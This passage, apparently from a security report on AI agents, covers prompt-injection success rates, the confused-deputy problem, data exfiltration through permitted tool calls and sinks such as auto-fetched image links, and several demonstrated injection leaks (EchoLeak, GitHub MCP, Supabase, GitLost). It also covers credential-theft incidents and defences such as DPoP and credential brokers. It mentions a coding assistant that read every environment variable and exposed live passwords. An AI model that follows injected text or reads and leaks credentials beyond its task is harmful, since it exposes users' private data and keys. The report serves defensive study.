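| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, before safeguards | 31.5% per attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with an attacker that adapts | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
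| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.87% | Cross |

The setting seems to matter at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but more than one in six succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 2.09% in the coding test that Fable 5 later took and 31.5% in the browser. A low rate in coding is therefore a poor guide to the risk of giving the same model a browser.

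OpenAI's results also show that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was about 75 times higher for indirect injection than for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. The model failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with another model trained to find weaknesses. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can often reject an overriding command outright, whereas it has to read and use the contents of an email to do its job.

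The probability of a breach in a real company depends on how many attackers try, what the agent can reach and what other checks surround it, so none of these percentages gives that probability. The figures also can't be used to rank models, because they come from different tests. VentureBeat contrasts the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 with another developer's robustness score of 0.963, which looks far better but measures resistance to known attacks in a single setting. The Opus figure comes from 129 browser environments and an attacker that adapted its approach to the model. Fixed tests understate what such an attacker can achieve, and Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* accordingly dismisses weak attacks as a guide to a system's susceptibility.

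Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat found that Google had published no comparable number for Gemini 3. The security vendor PromptArmor states in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have produced successful attacks on the Carbon version of Gemini 4. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The successful attacks mean that Carbon isn't immune, but the vendor's claim that no other benchmark is known to have produced any suggests that they are hard to find.

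### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker doesn't have to stop after one failure. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability `p`, independently of the others. All `n` attempts fail with probability `(1 − p)^n`, so the chance of at least one success is:

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

At a rate of 1%, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker would have an even chance after 69.

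| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

An attempt can take as little effort as sending an email. Someone could send Mara 100 different messages, or send one message to 100 companies whose assistants read their mail, and would need only one to work. If the number of attempts grows tenfold, a developer has to cut the share that succeed to about a tenth to keep the chance of at least one success the same.

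Real attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 78.6% after eight. Some situations were probably much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts added little there.

If 2% of attempts succeed against half of all assistants and none succeed against the other half, the average success rate is still 1%. But the probability that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant succeeds is about 43%, compared with 63% if every assistant had a 1% rate. For a given average rate, differences between assistants always lower this probability.

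The success rate can also rise during an attack, because an attacker who can see why one attempt failed may improve the next. The calculation therefore shows roughly how quickly small rates add up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent. Measuring success after many attempts, as Anthropic did, is more informative than extrapolating from one. Even with Opus 4.6's safeguards switched on, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 57.1% of cases.

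### Whether capabilities cure the confused deputy

Hardy was convinced that capabilities solve the problem if designers make them the foundation of a system, but thought that systems that added them to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

The argument is strong for borrowed access. Suppose the finance agent could use only the references that came with Mara's request. She has none for the salary table, so the agent couldn't query it for her, however she phrased the question. The agent would have no broad account of its own to use instead, and nobody would need to write a rule about salaries.

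But Mara gives her assistant a sentence instead of a set of references. Hardy's user would have given the compiler a reference to a particular output file, and the compiler's programmers would have decided in advance which reference each part of the program used. An agent's model matches words to references during the task, and anything it has read can affect the match.

Say Mara asks the assistant to answer questions from two suppliers, and the host gives it references to those two conversations only. A misleading sentence in one supplier's email could still lead the model to quote the other supplier's confidential prices in its reply. Mara supplied every reference, and the assistant used each one explicitly, as Hardy's design requires. The error is in which reference it used and for what purpose. Siu and colleagues raise the same objection to privilege separation in general, that it can't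 distinguish proper from improper uses of a permission the agent rightly has.

A defender of capabilities can answer that these references were too broad. Mara could have issued one that allowed the assistant to send only a single reply, with text she had approved. That would have prevented the leak, and it is a good approach when the message matters. But if Mara did this for every step, she would have to make all the decisions she wanted to delegate. When nobody can list a task's steps beforehand, something has to select the references along the way. If the model selects them, a stranger's email can influence the selection.

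The two sides are partly discussing different failures. Hardy's compiler had no way to specify which authority it intended to use, and capabilities provide one. An agent may specify its choice precisely but still have made it because of something it read. Capabilities don't correct that choice, but they limit the options. An assistant that holds references to only two conversations can't forward a letter from the personnel department, and a coding agent with no reference to the live database can't delete it, regardless of how the model interprets its task.

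## How data leave through permitted calls

Limiting what an assistant can read doesn't control what it does with the data afterwards. An assistant that may read one supplier's prices and write to another supplier can pass the prices on. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem of letting a program work on confidential data without letting it send the data to anyone except its caller.

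In Lampson's setting, a customer runs someone else's program on the customer's own data. Computer systems of the time could already stop the program from opening files the customer hadn't given it access to, but they couldn't stop it from passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Such a leak is harder to detect than a calculation error, which produces wrong answers, because a leak usually leaves no evidence.

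Lampson listed ways a program could leak data to its owner. It could keep the data until its owner next used it, write them to a file the owner can read, or send a message. It could encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that another program could read a slow signal from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, meaning one not intended to carry information.

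The simplest rule is total isolation: a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical. A looser rule allows calls to programs that are trusted or also confined. If a program must use an outward channel, such as a bill, the caller must determine everything that goes into it. The caller would therefore calculate the bill, and the program could only accept or refuse the job.

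Total isolation would leave Mara's assistant with no tools. Confining every program it calls would mean confining the mail system, whose purpose is to send things out. If Mara had to determine the content of every outgoing message, she would be writing the messages herself. Lampson's program leaked because its owner had written it to, but Mara's assistant could leak even if her employer had written all of its code, because a stranger's email or the model's own mistake could still determine what goes into a message.

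### Two permitted calls, one forbidden flow

A source is a place an agent reads data from, and a sink is a place it can send data to. Many places are both. For example, the assistant can read text from Mara's mailbox and send text out through it. Exfiltration is moving data to a recipient who is not permitted to have them.

Suppose Mara covers for the payroll clerk in December, and her employer lets the assistant read the payroll table for her. The assistant can already send mail. Something misleads the model, and it proposes two calls:

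```
call 1:  query_payroll(month = "2026-11")
         needs payroll.read: allowed
         result: names and salaries

call 2:  send_mail(to = an outside address, body = result of call 1)
         needs mail.send: allowed
```

The salaries reach an outsider even though both services apply their own rules correctly. Mara is allowed to read the payroll table this month, and she writes to people outside the company every day.

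Services check permission one call at a time, while the harm lies in the dependence of the second call's arguments on the first call's result. If the body had come from the invoice summary, the second call would have been harmless, with the same tool, recipient and scope. If the assistant had sent its email first and read the payroll table afterwards, the email could not have contained the salaries. In short:

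`allowed(call 1) and allowed(call 2) does not imply allowed(flow from 1 to 2)`

Surapani and colleagues point out that a call to send mail can pass every check on the form of its arguments even when its body contains customer data from a different task. The mail system could inspect the body, but a number such as 4,100 might be a salary or the price of a photocopier. The model may also reword what it read, as models often did in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

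*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, holds that permission to move data across one boundary does not establish permission to move them across the next. In its example, an assistant that prepares a report from approved records needs separate permissions to read the records, send them to an outside processing service, share the draft with a reviewing agent, and deliver the result.

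The two calls can also be days apart. Lampson required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next, but many agents have a memory. When Mara hands payroll back in January, her assistant loses `payroll.read`, but in February it can still email any salaries it has saved. A check of February's calls alone would find no payroll query. Zhou and Zhang list this among the open difficulties, since an agent can keep a stored result after losing the right to read its source.

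### Why removing the "send" tool is not enough

Published accounts of leaks involve a fairly small number of sinks.

| Sink | How the data leave | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | In an email or chat message | The addressee |
| Writes to shared or public places | In a comment, a shared folder or a database field | Anyone who can read that place, now or later |
| Web requests | As part of a web address, a search query or a form | Whoever runs the site |
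| Network access from executed code | Through a connection that a script opens | Any machine the network allows the script to reach |
| Results shown to the wrong user | In the agent's answer | The person who asked |

Removing the mail-sending tool, which is probably what an operator worried about leaks would do first, addresses only the first row. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that any tool able to make a web request can pass data to an attacker, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. A web address can contain text, and the site's owner sees every address requested from the site. A tool that fetches web pages can therefore send data out, even though it appears only to read and changes nothing on the user's side.

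Data can leave without a tool call. If the model's answer refers to an image on another site, the program that displays the answer may fetch the image automatically. A check on tool calls would miss that request.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent is exposed to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A single tool can supply all three. Mara's mail tool, for example, reads confidential messages, delivers text from anyone who knows her address, and sends replies.

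The rule is appealing because a user can apply it by looking at a list of tools, without judging how well a model resists injection. Willison advises users never to combine all three, because products advertised as catching 95% of attacks still let some through, and 95% is a failing grade in web security. But following this advice would stop Mara's assistant from answering a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice, which requires all three.

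Of the three, a leak always requires private data and an outward channel, provided that "outward channel" covers every row of the table above, but it doesn't require hostile text. Suppose Mara asks the assistant to send the payroll total to the company's outside accountant, and it attaches the whole payroll table or picks the wrong Daniel from her address book. The experiment by Ma and colleagues didn't involve an attacker either.

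An agent can leak data even through its connection to its own model, without anyone injecting an instruction. At each step the host sends the model everything in its context, often to another company's computers. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, summarises an experiment by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. Third parties later visited some of the addresses and used some of the credentials. Dragos reported evidence that attackers had broken into some providers, and that some companies in marketplaces for model access had looked at customers' prompts without authorisation.

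The trifecta is therefore a rule about theft by injection. It is too lenient as a test for leaks in general, because an agent with private data and an outward channel passes as long as it reads only trusted text. Microsoft (2026) uses a stricter version for automated work on GitHub. It treats any AI workflow that processes untrusted content as high-risk if the workflow also has at least one of the following: access to secrets, file-reading tools or an outward channel.

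Operators also have to treat text from companies they have chosen to deal with as untrusted. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba's cloud service had been sending AI agents prompts requesting local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba described the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop sending them. When the service that supplies the text also receives the agent's next request, the operator can't close that route for data to leave without giving up the service.

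### Four documented leaks

Security researchers demonstrated each of the leaks below. None is a known theft.

| Case | Credential used | Data reachable | Sink | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | The victim's own read access | Every email and file the victim could open | An image that the chat window fetched automatically | Microsoft changed its servers; customers had nothing to do |
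| GitHub MCP server (2025) | The user's GitHub account access | The user's private repositories | A public pull request (a proposed code change) | No complete fix in the server; GitHub later added scanning for credentials |
| Supabase MCP server (2025) | A database role exempt from row-level rules | Potentially the whole database | A text field that the attacker could read | Optional restricted modes, and advice to keep agents away from live data |
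| GitLost, in GitHub Agentic Workflows (2026) | The workflow's read access across an organisation | The organisation's private repositories | A public comment | No code fix as of July 2026 |

#### EchoLeak

Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, could not send email on its own, but Aim Security, the company that found the EchoLeak vulnerability, got data out through the answer Copilot displayed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves an outsider's email along with internal files. Its answer then refers to an image whose web address contains confidential text, and the chat window requests that address without anyone clicking.

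Three safeguards failed in turn. A filter for injected instructions did not recognise the email as an attack. Another filter, which removes outside links from answers, missed links written in one particular format. The chat window would load images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from other sites on request, so data sent to the service could be passed on to a site that was not approved.

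Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a working product, but Aim's attack was a demonstration, and Willison's list has similar reports about ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and others going back to April 2023.

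Willison observes that vendors usually respond by blocking the specific channel the attack used to send data out. This stops the reported attack but leaves the agent with the same access to private data. In June 2026 Varonis found a different way to take data from Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three flaws in Copilot's Enterprise Search that exposed emails, meeting details, login codes and company files after one click. The instruction arrived in a link to a genuine Microsoft address instead of in an email. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, according to The Next Web.

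#### The GitHub MCP server

Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a user asks an agent to look at the open issues in such a repository. One issue contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to read the user's private repositories and copy parts of them into a public pull request. In the demonstration, this exposed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

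Every tool did what its developers intended. By default, the host, Claude Desktop, asked the user to confirm each call, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching the calls. The company concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server.

Invariant Labs proposed letting an agent work with only one repository per session. Unlike a scope, this rule checks each call against earlier ones. It would have stopped the leak, but it would also stop a developer's agent from copying a fix between two projects. The company sold software that enforces such rules, so it had an interest in recommending this one.

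In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets. The scan can catch a leaked access key because keys have a recognisable format, which a salary or a plan to emigrate does not.

#### The Supabase MCP server

Supabase hosts databases for application developers, who can use row-level security to limit which rows each user can see. General Analysis, a security company, imagined a developer who asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. Customers write the tickets, so a ticket can contain instructions for the agent. The agent follows these instructions, reads private tables and writes their contents into a field that the customer can see.

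The sink in this case is inside the database. The application shows the stolen data to the attacker, as it would show any reply from the support team. A firewall monitoring the agent's outgoing traffic would detect only ordinary database queries.

Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) quotes General Analysis as saying that the agent used a role called `service_role`, which "bypasses all row-level security". In its reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase said that MCP does not bypass these protections but acknowledged that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. The two accounts are compatible because row-level security stayed in force for the roles it applies to, which did not include the agent's.

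No Supabase customer had reported a leak through MCP. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using a second model to spot dangerous content, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. A read-only mode would have blocked this route, because the agent could not have written to the ticket. Supabase still considers injection the main concern in that mode, since the model can read the private data and may reveal them in some other way.

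Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to live data. Supabase also acknowledges that many people who build applications with AI have only a live database.

#### GitLost

The best-documented case of 2026 closely resembles the one from the year before. It involved GitHub Agentic Workflows, which let developers describe an automated job in ordinary language for an AI agent to carry out. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that the security company Noma tested. When someone assigned an issue, the agent read it and posted a comment in reply. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers filed an ordinary-looking issue on a public repository, and the agent's comment included content from a private one.

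Press reports disagreed about where the fault lay. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* blames a defect in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration. The configuration was clearly part of the problem, because replying to a public bug report rarely requires access to private code. But GitHub's product allowed a workflow to have both permissions, and an operator who checked each one separately might have found nothing wrong. In July, The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that the flaw had no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented it.

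#### What the lack of known thefts means

Attackers are trying similar attacks outside the laboratory. Microsoft began its research after finding injection attempts in public repositories whose workflows used AI tools from several vendors. Some of the injected instructions were hidden from people viewing the page but readable by the model. Microsoft's observation doesn't show that any of these attempts obtained data.

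The lack of known thefts in the four cases is only weak reassurance, for the reason Lampson gave. According to Reddy and Gujral, a victim of EchoLeak would have noticed at most a broken image. The service logs would have shown Copilot reading files that the employee was entitled to read.

### Aggregation

In all four cases, an agent carried existing text from a source to a sink. Information can also leak when an agent combines many permitted reads and infers something that none of them contains.

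Back in her usual job, Mara may see the monthly pay total for each department but not anyone's salary. Marketing's total was €84,000 in October, when it had 20 employees. In November it was €88,100, with one new employee and no other changes. The new employee's salary is the difference:

`88,100 − 84,000 = 4,100`

The database correctly allowed both queries, and neither returned that figure. If Mara asks her assistant why marketing's costs rose, it may subtract one total from the other and tell her the result. The sink is then the assistant's answer, and the recipient is Mara, who was entitled to both totals.

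Combining records can expose confidential information even when no calculation is involved. An invoice from a law firm that handles mergers, three meetings with a competitor's directors and a hotel booking near the competitor's head office could together reveal a planned takeover. The employee whose credentials the agent uses could have worked this out from the same records, but would have had to think of looking and then spend an afternoon reading them. An agent may read all of them for a routine expense summary. Permissions that seemed safe when a person used them can therefore expose more when an agent uses them.

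Surapani and colleagues name limits on aggregation as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorisation for agents. The problem is hard partly because records can be combined in too many ways for an administrator to check which combinations are revealing. Among 1,000 records there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system keeps a history of each session and refuses prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that someone has specified adequate restrictions and that the system decides on requests one at a time. If it checked two requests at the same moment, each might look harmless because neither would be in the history yet. Bounded Agents also enforces budgets, but a cap on the number of reads would have to be very low to protect the marketing employee, whose salary took only two reads to obtain.

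## How the credentials themselves are exposed and reused

A credential leaks through the same sinks as any other data, but whoever receives it gains access as well as information. If Mara's assistant leaks the key to the payroll database instead of a single salary, the recipient can read every salary and come back next month for the new ones, without involving the assistant.

### Misuse through the agent and theft of the credential

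An attacker who misleads the assistant through a supplier's email can get it to use Mara's credential in ways its tools allow, but never holds the credential. The host still shows its approval prompts and records each call. The misuse can continue only while the misleading text, or a note the assistant saved from it, still affects the model and the host is running, so an administrator can end it by stopping the host.

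Someone who copies the mail key from a settings file can use it without the assistant, even from another country while Mara's laptop is off. The host's prompts, logs and limits don't apply to that use. The key also allows every operation the mail service permits for it, which may include deleting the whole mailbox even if the mail tool can't. The access lasts until the key expires or someone revokes it.

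Misusing an assistant can lead to the theft of its credentials. For example, a misled assistant with a tool for running code may read a key from its environment and include it in a message. If an administrator notices only the odd message and restarts the assistant, the thief still has a working key.

### Places of exposure

The IETF draft's ban on giving models access to credentials is easiest to follow for credentials that the host attaches to calls, but the results of a tool call can also contain credentials. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review and read all of the computer's environment variables instead. Across ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing live production passwords and HR tokens.

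The assistant may have needed only one setting, but a tool that reads a file usually returns all of it, and the host adds the result to the model's context. The assistant admitted the leak, but Udinmwen notes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so a correction in one session may have no effect in the next. Passwords like these usually work until someone changes them. TechRadar tagged the story with a product of the security company NordLayer, so the account may come from a vendor. A single case also doesn't show how often this happens.

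Running an agent inside an automated build is also risky, because the build needs keys for the services it publishes software to, and the agent may be able to reach them. Microsoft found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs a coding agent inside a build, could expose the build's secrets when it processed untrusted text from GitHub.

Developers often keep credentials in plain text on the machines where their agents run. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, lists environment files, cloud settings folders, shell history (the record of commands typed into a terminal) and MCP configuration files as places where they do this. It found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages and confirmed that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. The rest may include secrets it could not test. GitGuardian partly blames quickstart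 guides that tell developers to paste credentials into configuration files.

Agents also write secrets into files. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that when developers told Anthropic's coding agent to stop asking for a particular approval, the agent saved the approval in a local settings file, along with any secret in the approved command. Some developers later published that file with the rest of their project. The security company Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in such files and another 1,160 in shared settings files, chat transcripts and git history. Git history keeps earlier versions of a project, so a key deleted from the current version can still be found there.

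Credentials are hard to remove from transcripts, which are a kind of log. A transcript may record everything the model read, including a password in the middle of a long configuration file, and a scanner that looks for the format of access keys can miss the password.

A company that keeps credentials out of its own files can still lose them through an integration service, an outside product that connects the company's applications to one another. The service stores a token for each customer's connection, so a single break-in can expose hundreds of companies.

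### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, sells an AI chat agent called Drift. Customers gave Drift an OAuth token when they connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which hold records of clients, sales and support requests. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder used stolen tokens to export large volumes of these records. The thefts began by 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, so the stolen ones had worked for at least twelve days. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's investigators knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

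Salesforce received genuine tokens from someone who wasn't supposed to have them, so the thefts didn't require misleading the chat agent or exploiting a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

The intruder also held tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not to other mailboxes at the same company. Google confirmed this part of the theft on 28 August and then revoked the email tokens. They had stayed valid after the first round of revocations more than a week earlier, because revoking a service's tokens at one destination does not revoke those it holds for another.

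Larsen and colleagues judge that the intruder's main aim was to collect more credentials. After exporting the records, the intruder searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support requests are likely to contain these because customers paste them in when asking for help. The revocation on 20 August did not affect these credentials, so each affected company had to search its own records for secrets and replace every one it found.

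### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM lets developers reach many companies' models through one interface. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, notes that it exists to hold API keys for dozens of AI services, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the added code stole credentials and opened a back door. The stolen data included cloud credentials, model API keys, database passwords and SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines.

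heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* reports that the two versions were available on 24 March from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC. TeamPCP could publish them because it had the maintainer's credentials, which it had obtained by attacking Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process. The security company Endor Labs believes the group had been moving from project to project since late February, using the credentials it stole from one to enter the next. Hartman attributes the attack's success to LiteLLM's concentration of long-lived credentials in one place. That explains the size of the damage better than the break-in, which began with a credential stolen elsewhere.

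Nobody has a firm count of the victims. Hartman gives an estimate of 500,000 corporate identities, while heise mentions projections of several hundred thousand systems, based on LiteLLM's 3.4 million downloads a day. If those downloads were spread evenly through the day, there were about 760,000 while the malicious versions were available. The number of affected systems was probably well below this, since automated builds download the same package repeatedly and many projects stay on an older version.

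Removing the packages from PyPI prevented new infections, but the stolen credentials stayed valid until their owners replaced them. If an owner replaced a key before cleaning the machine, the attacker could have stolen the new key through the back door too.

Microsoft's customers faced a similar clean-up in November, after attackers exploited a flaw in Azure API Management, a gateway that stores keys for the services behind it. The targets included Norwegian energy firms, among them Equinor and Skagerak Energi (Kovacs, *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms*, 2026). *Azure API Management Flaw Let Attackers Walk Off With Stored Secrets* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that Microsoft found the flaw on 18 November and fixed it the next day, but that the fix didn't revoke credentials the attackers already had.

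### Application secrets in public code

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX, a framework in which AI agents carry out security tests, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. A program uses such a secret to log in to its own account, as in the client-credentials grant.

The secrets gave attackers the same access as the applications. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that from 28 October attackers at a single network address used leaked but still valid credentials to sign in to other organisations' Microsoft accounts. In one case they took data from storage accounts and from Azure Key Vault, which holds keys and passwords, and used the victim's AI services.

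Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes an intrusion in which an AI agent was taking data from a Key Vault five minutes after starting its search. Some of the agent's requests had failed on a technical error, and it corrected them in about 28 seconds without human help. The article is sponsored content by a GitGuardian employee, but the timings come from Microsoft.

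The victims may not have used AI agents themselves. They left a secret valid after it had become public, and a company whose own agent logs in with an application secret can make the same mistake.

### The Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 involved an AI tool and stolen credentials. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September, they contacted another engineer with a false job offer, and a coding test for the job installed malware.

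On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers out of Binance's wallets. In the first four minutes they drained 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets.

The published findings show that the attackers used the AI tool to gain control of two developers' systems, but not whether the tool had broad permissions of its own or acted with those of the engineer whose computer the attackers held. With broad permissions of its own, it would have been a confused deputy, whereas with the engineer's permissions it might have added speed and convenience but no new access. The transfers relied on stolen credentials, so restricting the AI tool on 29 October would have been too late. Binance has since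 rebuilt systems and decommissioned credentials associated with the affected engineers, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026).

### Short lifetimes

A thief who copies a token at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left to use it, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 30 seconds for a one-minute token. An agent as fast as the one in Microsoft's case could do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, but the shorter token would often expire before the agent could use it.

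In that case, however, the lifetime of the access tokens hardly mattered, because the agent held the application secret and could obtain new ones. The Drift thieves could do the same with the refresh tokens they had. A thief's access lasts as long as the longest-lived credential they copied, unless someone revokes it, so a company that shortens only the lifetime of its access tokens may gain very little.

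Companies can also replace the longer-lived secrets on a schedule, but even daily changes can be too slow. The FBI reported that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security. Frequent changes also don't help while an attacker still controls the machine that receives the new secret. If Binance's developers had used credentials that expired every hour, attackers who controlled their systems could have waited for the next one.

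An agent with very short-lived tokens depends on the server that issues them. If that server fails for ten minutes, an agent with one-minute tokens has to stop. Kasselman and colleagues still consider automatic renewal more reliable than managing expiry dates by hand, because nobody has to remember to replace a credential before it expires.

A short token lifetime does almost nothing to prevent misuse through the agent, because the host fetches a new token whenever the old one expires, whether the model is carrying out Mara's request or an instruction it read in an email.

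### Tokens bound to a key

The alternative to a bearer token is a token tied to a private key. Anyone using the token must prove with each request that they hold the key. The best-known way to do this for access tokens is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), an OAuth extension.

The assistant's host generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public one to the authorisation server, which puts a hash of it into the access token. For every request, the host then writes a short proof and signs it with the private key. In simplified form, Mara's mail search would carry these two items:

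```
token:  client = office-assistant
        scope  = mail.read
        key    = SHA-256(assistant's public key)

proof:  request    = POST to the mail tool server
        time       = 10:42:07
        id         = 7c41
        token      = SHA-256(the token above)
        public key = assistant's public key
        signature, made with the assistant's private key
```

The tool server uses the public key to check the signature, then hashes that key and compares the result with the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent and belongs to this request and this token. If it stores the identifiers of earlier proofs, it can refuse a proof that arrives twice. Someone who finds the token in a log can't create a new proof, because the private key was never in the request.

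Mutual TLS requires both the agent and the server to prove that they hold private keys when they set up an encrypted connection. On an ordinary secure website, only the server does this. The authorisation server can also put a hash of the agent's certificate into the token. A thief who has only the token can't then open another connection and prove possession of that certificate's key.

Kasselman and colleagues describe the limits of both approaches. Gateways and proxies often end one encrypted connection and start another, so the tool server behind them receives the gateway's identity instead of the agent's. A signed proof can pass through a gateway intact, but it isn't tied to the connection, so an eavesdropper who captured the whole request might be able to resend it. Short expiry times and unique identifiers reduce this risk. A DPoP proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which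 contains an MCP call's arguments. The form of HTTP Message Signatures that Kasselman and colleagues recommend includes a hash of the body, so changing the arguments would invalidate the signature.

All of these methods depend on keeping the private key secret. Malicious code like LiteLLM's, which collects credentials from the machine it runs on, could take a key stored in a file along with the token. A security chip can hold the key and sign requests without releasing it, which makes the key much harder to copy. Malware on the machine may still be able to have the chip sign requests, but only until someone removes the malware.

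It can't do anything about an agent that a stranger is steering. Suppose an attacker wants to search Mara's mail for bank details, and compare two ways of trying:

| The tool server's check | Attacker with a copy of the token | Assistant misled by the attacker's email |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and current? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover this operation? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the holder of the private key sign the proof? | No | Yes |
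| Result | Refused | Allowed |

In the last column, the model proposes the search and the host signs it, as it signs every call. The proof is correct because the assistant did send the request. A signature identifies the program that made a call but not the text that led the model to propose it, and a better signing method wouldn't change that.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate component that holds the long-lived credentials an agent would otherwise keep. In one version, the agent sends the broker a request without a credential, and the broker attaches one and forwards the request, so there is no key on the agent's machine for a script to steal. In another version, the broker gives the agent a token for each action.

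Hartman, an instructor at the security training organisation SANS, proposes a broker of the second kind in an early draft for the IETF. One part of the broker decides whether to approve a request and has no access to credentials. The other issues credentials but acts only on signed approvals from the first. Each token expires within seconds or minutes and is bound to the agent's key through DPoP.

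Hartman's example is an agent that monitors cloud computers. It reads performance figures, queries a database, opens a ticket if something looks wrong and notifies the team on duty. Without a broker, it would hold four long-lived credentials the whole time. When the agent asks to read the figures, the broker gives it a read-only token valid for 60 seconds. It has to ask again before it can query the database.

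According to Hartman, an attacker who takes over the agent at that point has a single token with less than a minute left, and can't reach the other three services because no credentials for them exist yet. This is convincing for an attacker who steals the token, but one who is still steering the agent can have it request the next token, since the agent legitimately needs all four for its normal work. The broker checks the agent's identity, the requested scope and whether the request fits past behaviour, but a harmful database query might pass all three checks. The agent also submits a description of what it needs, which a misled model could get wrong in the attacker's favour.

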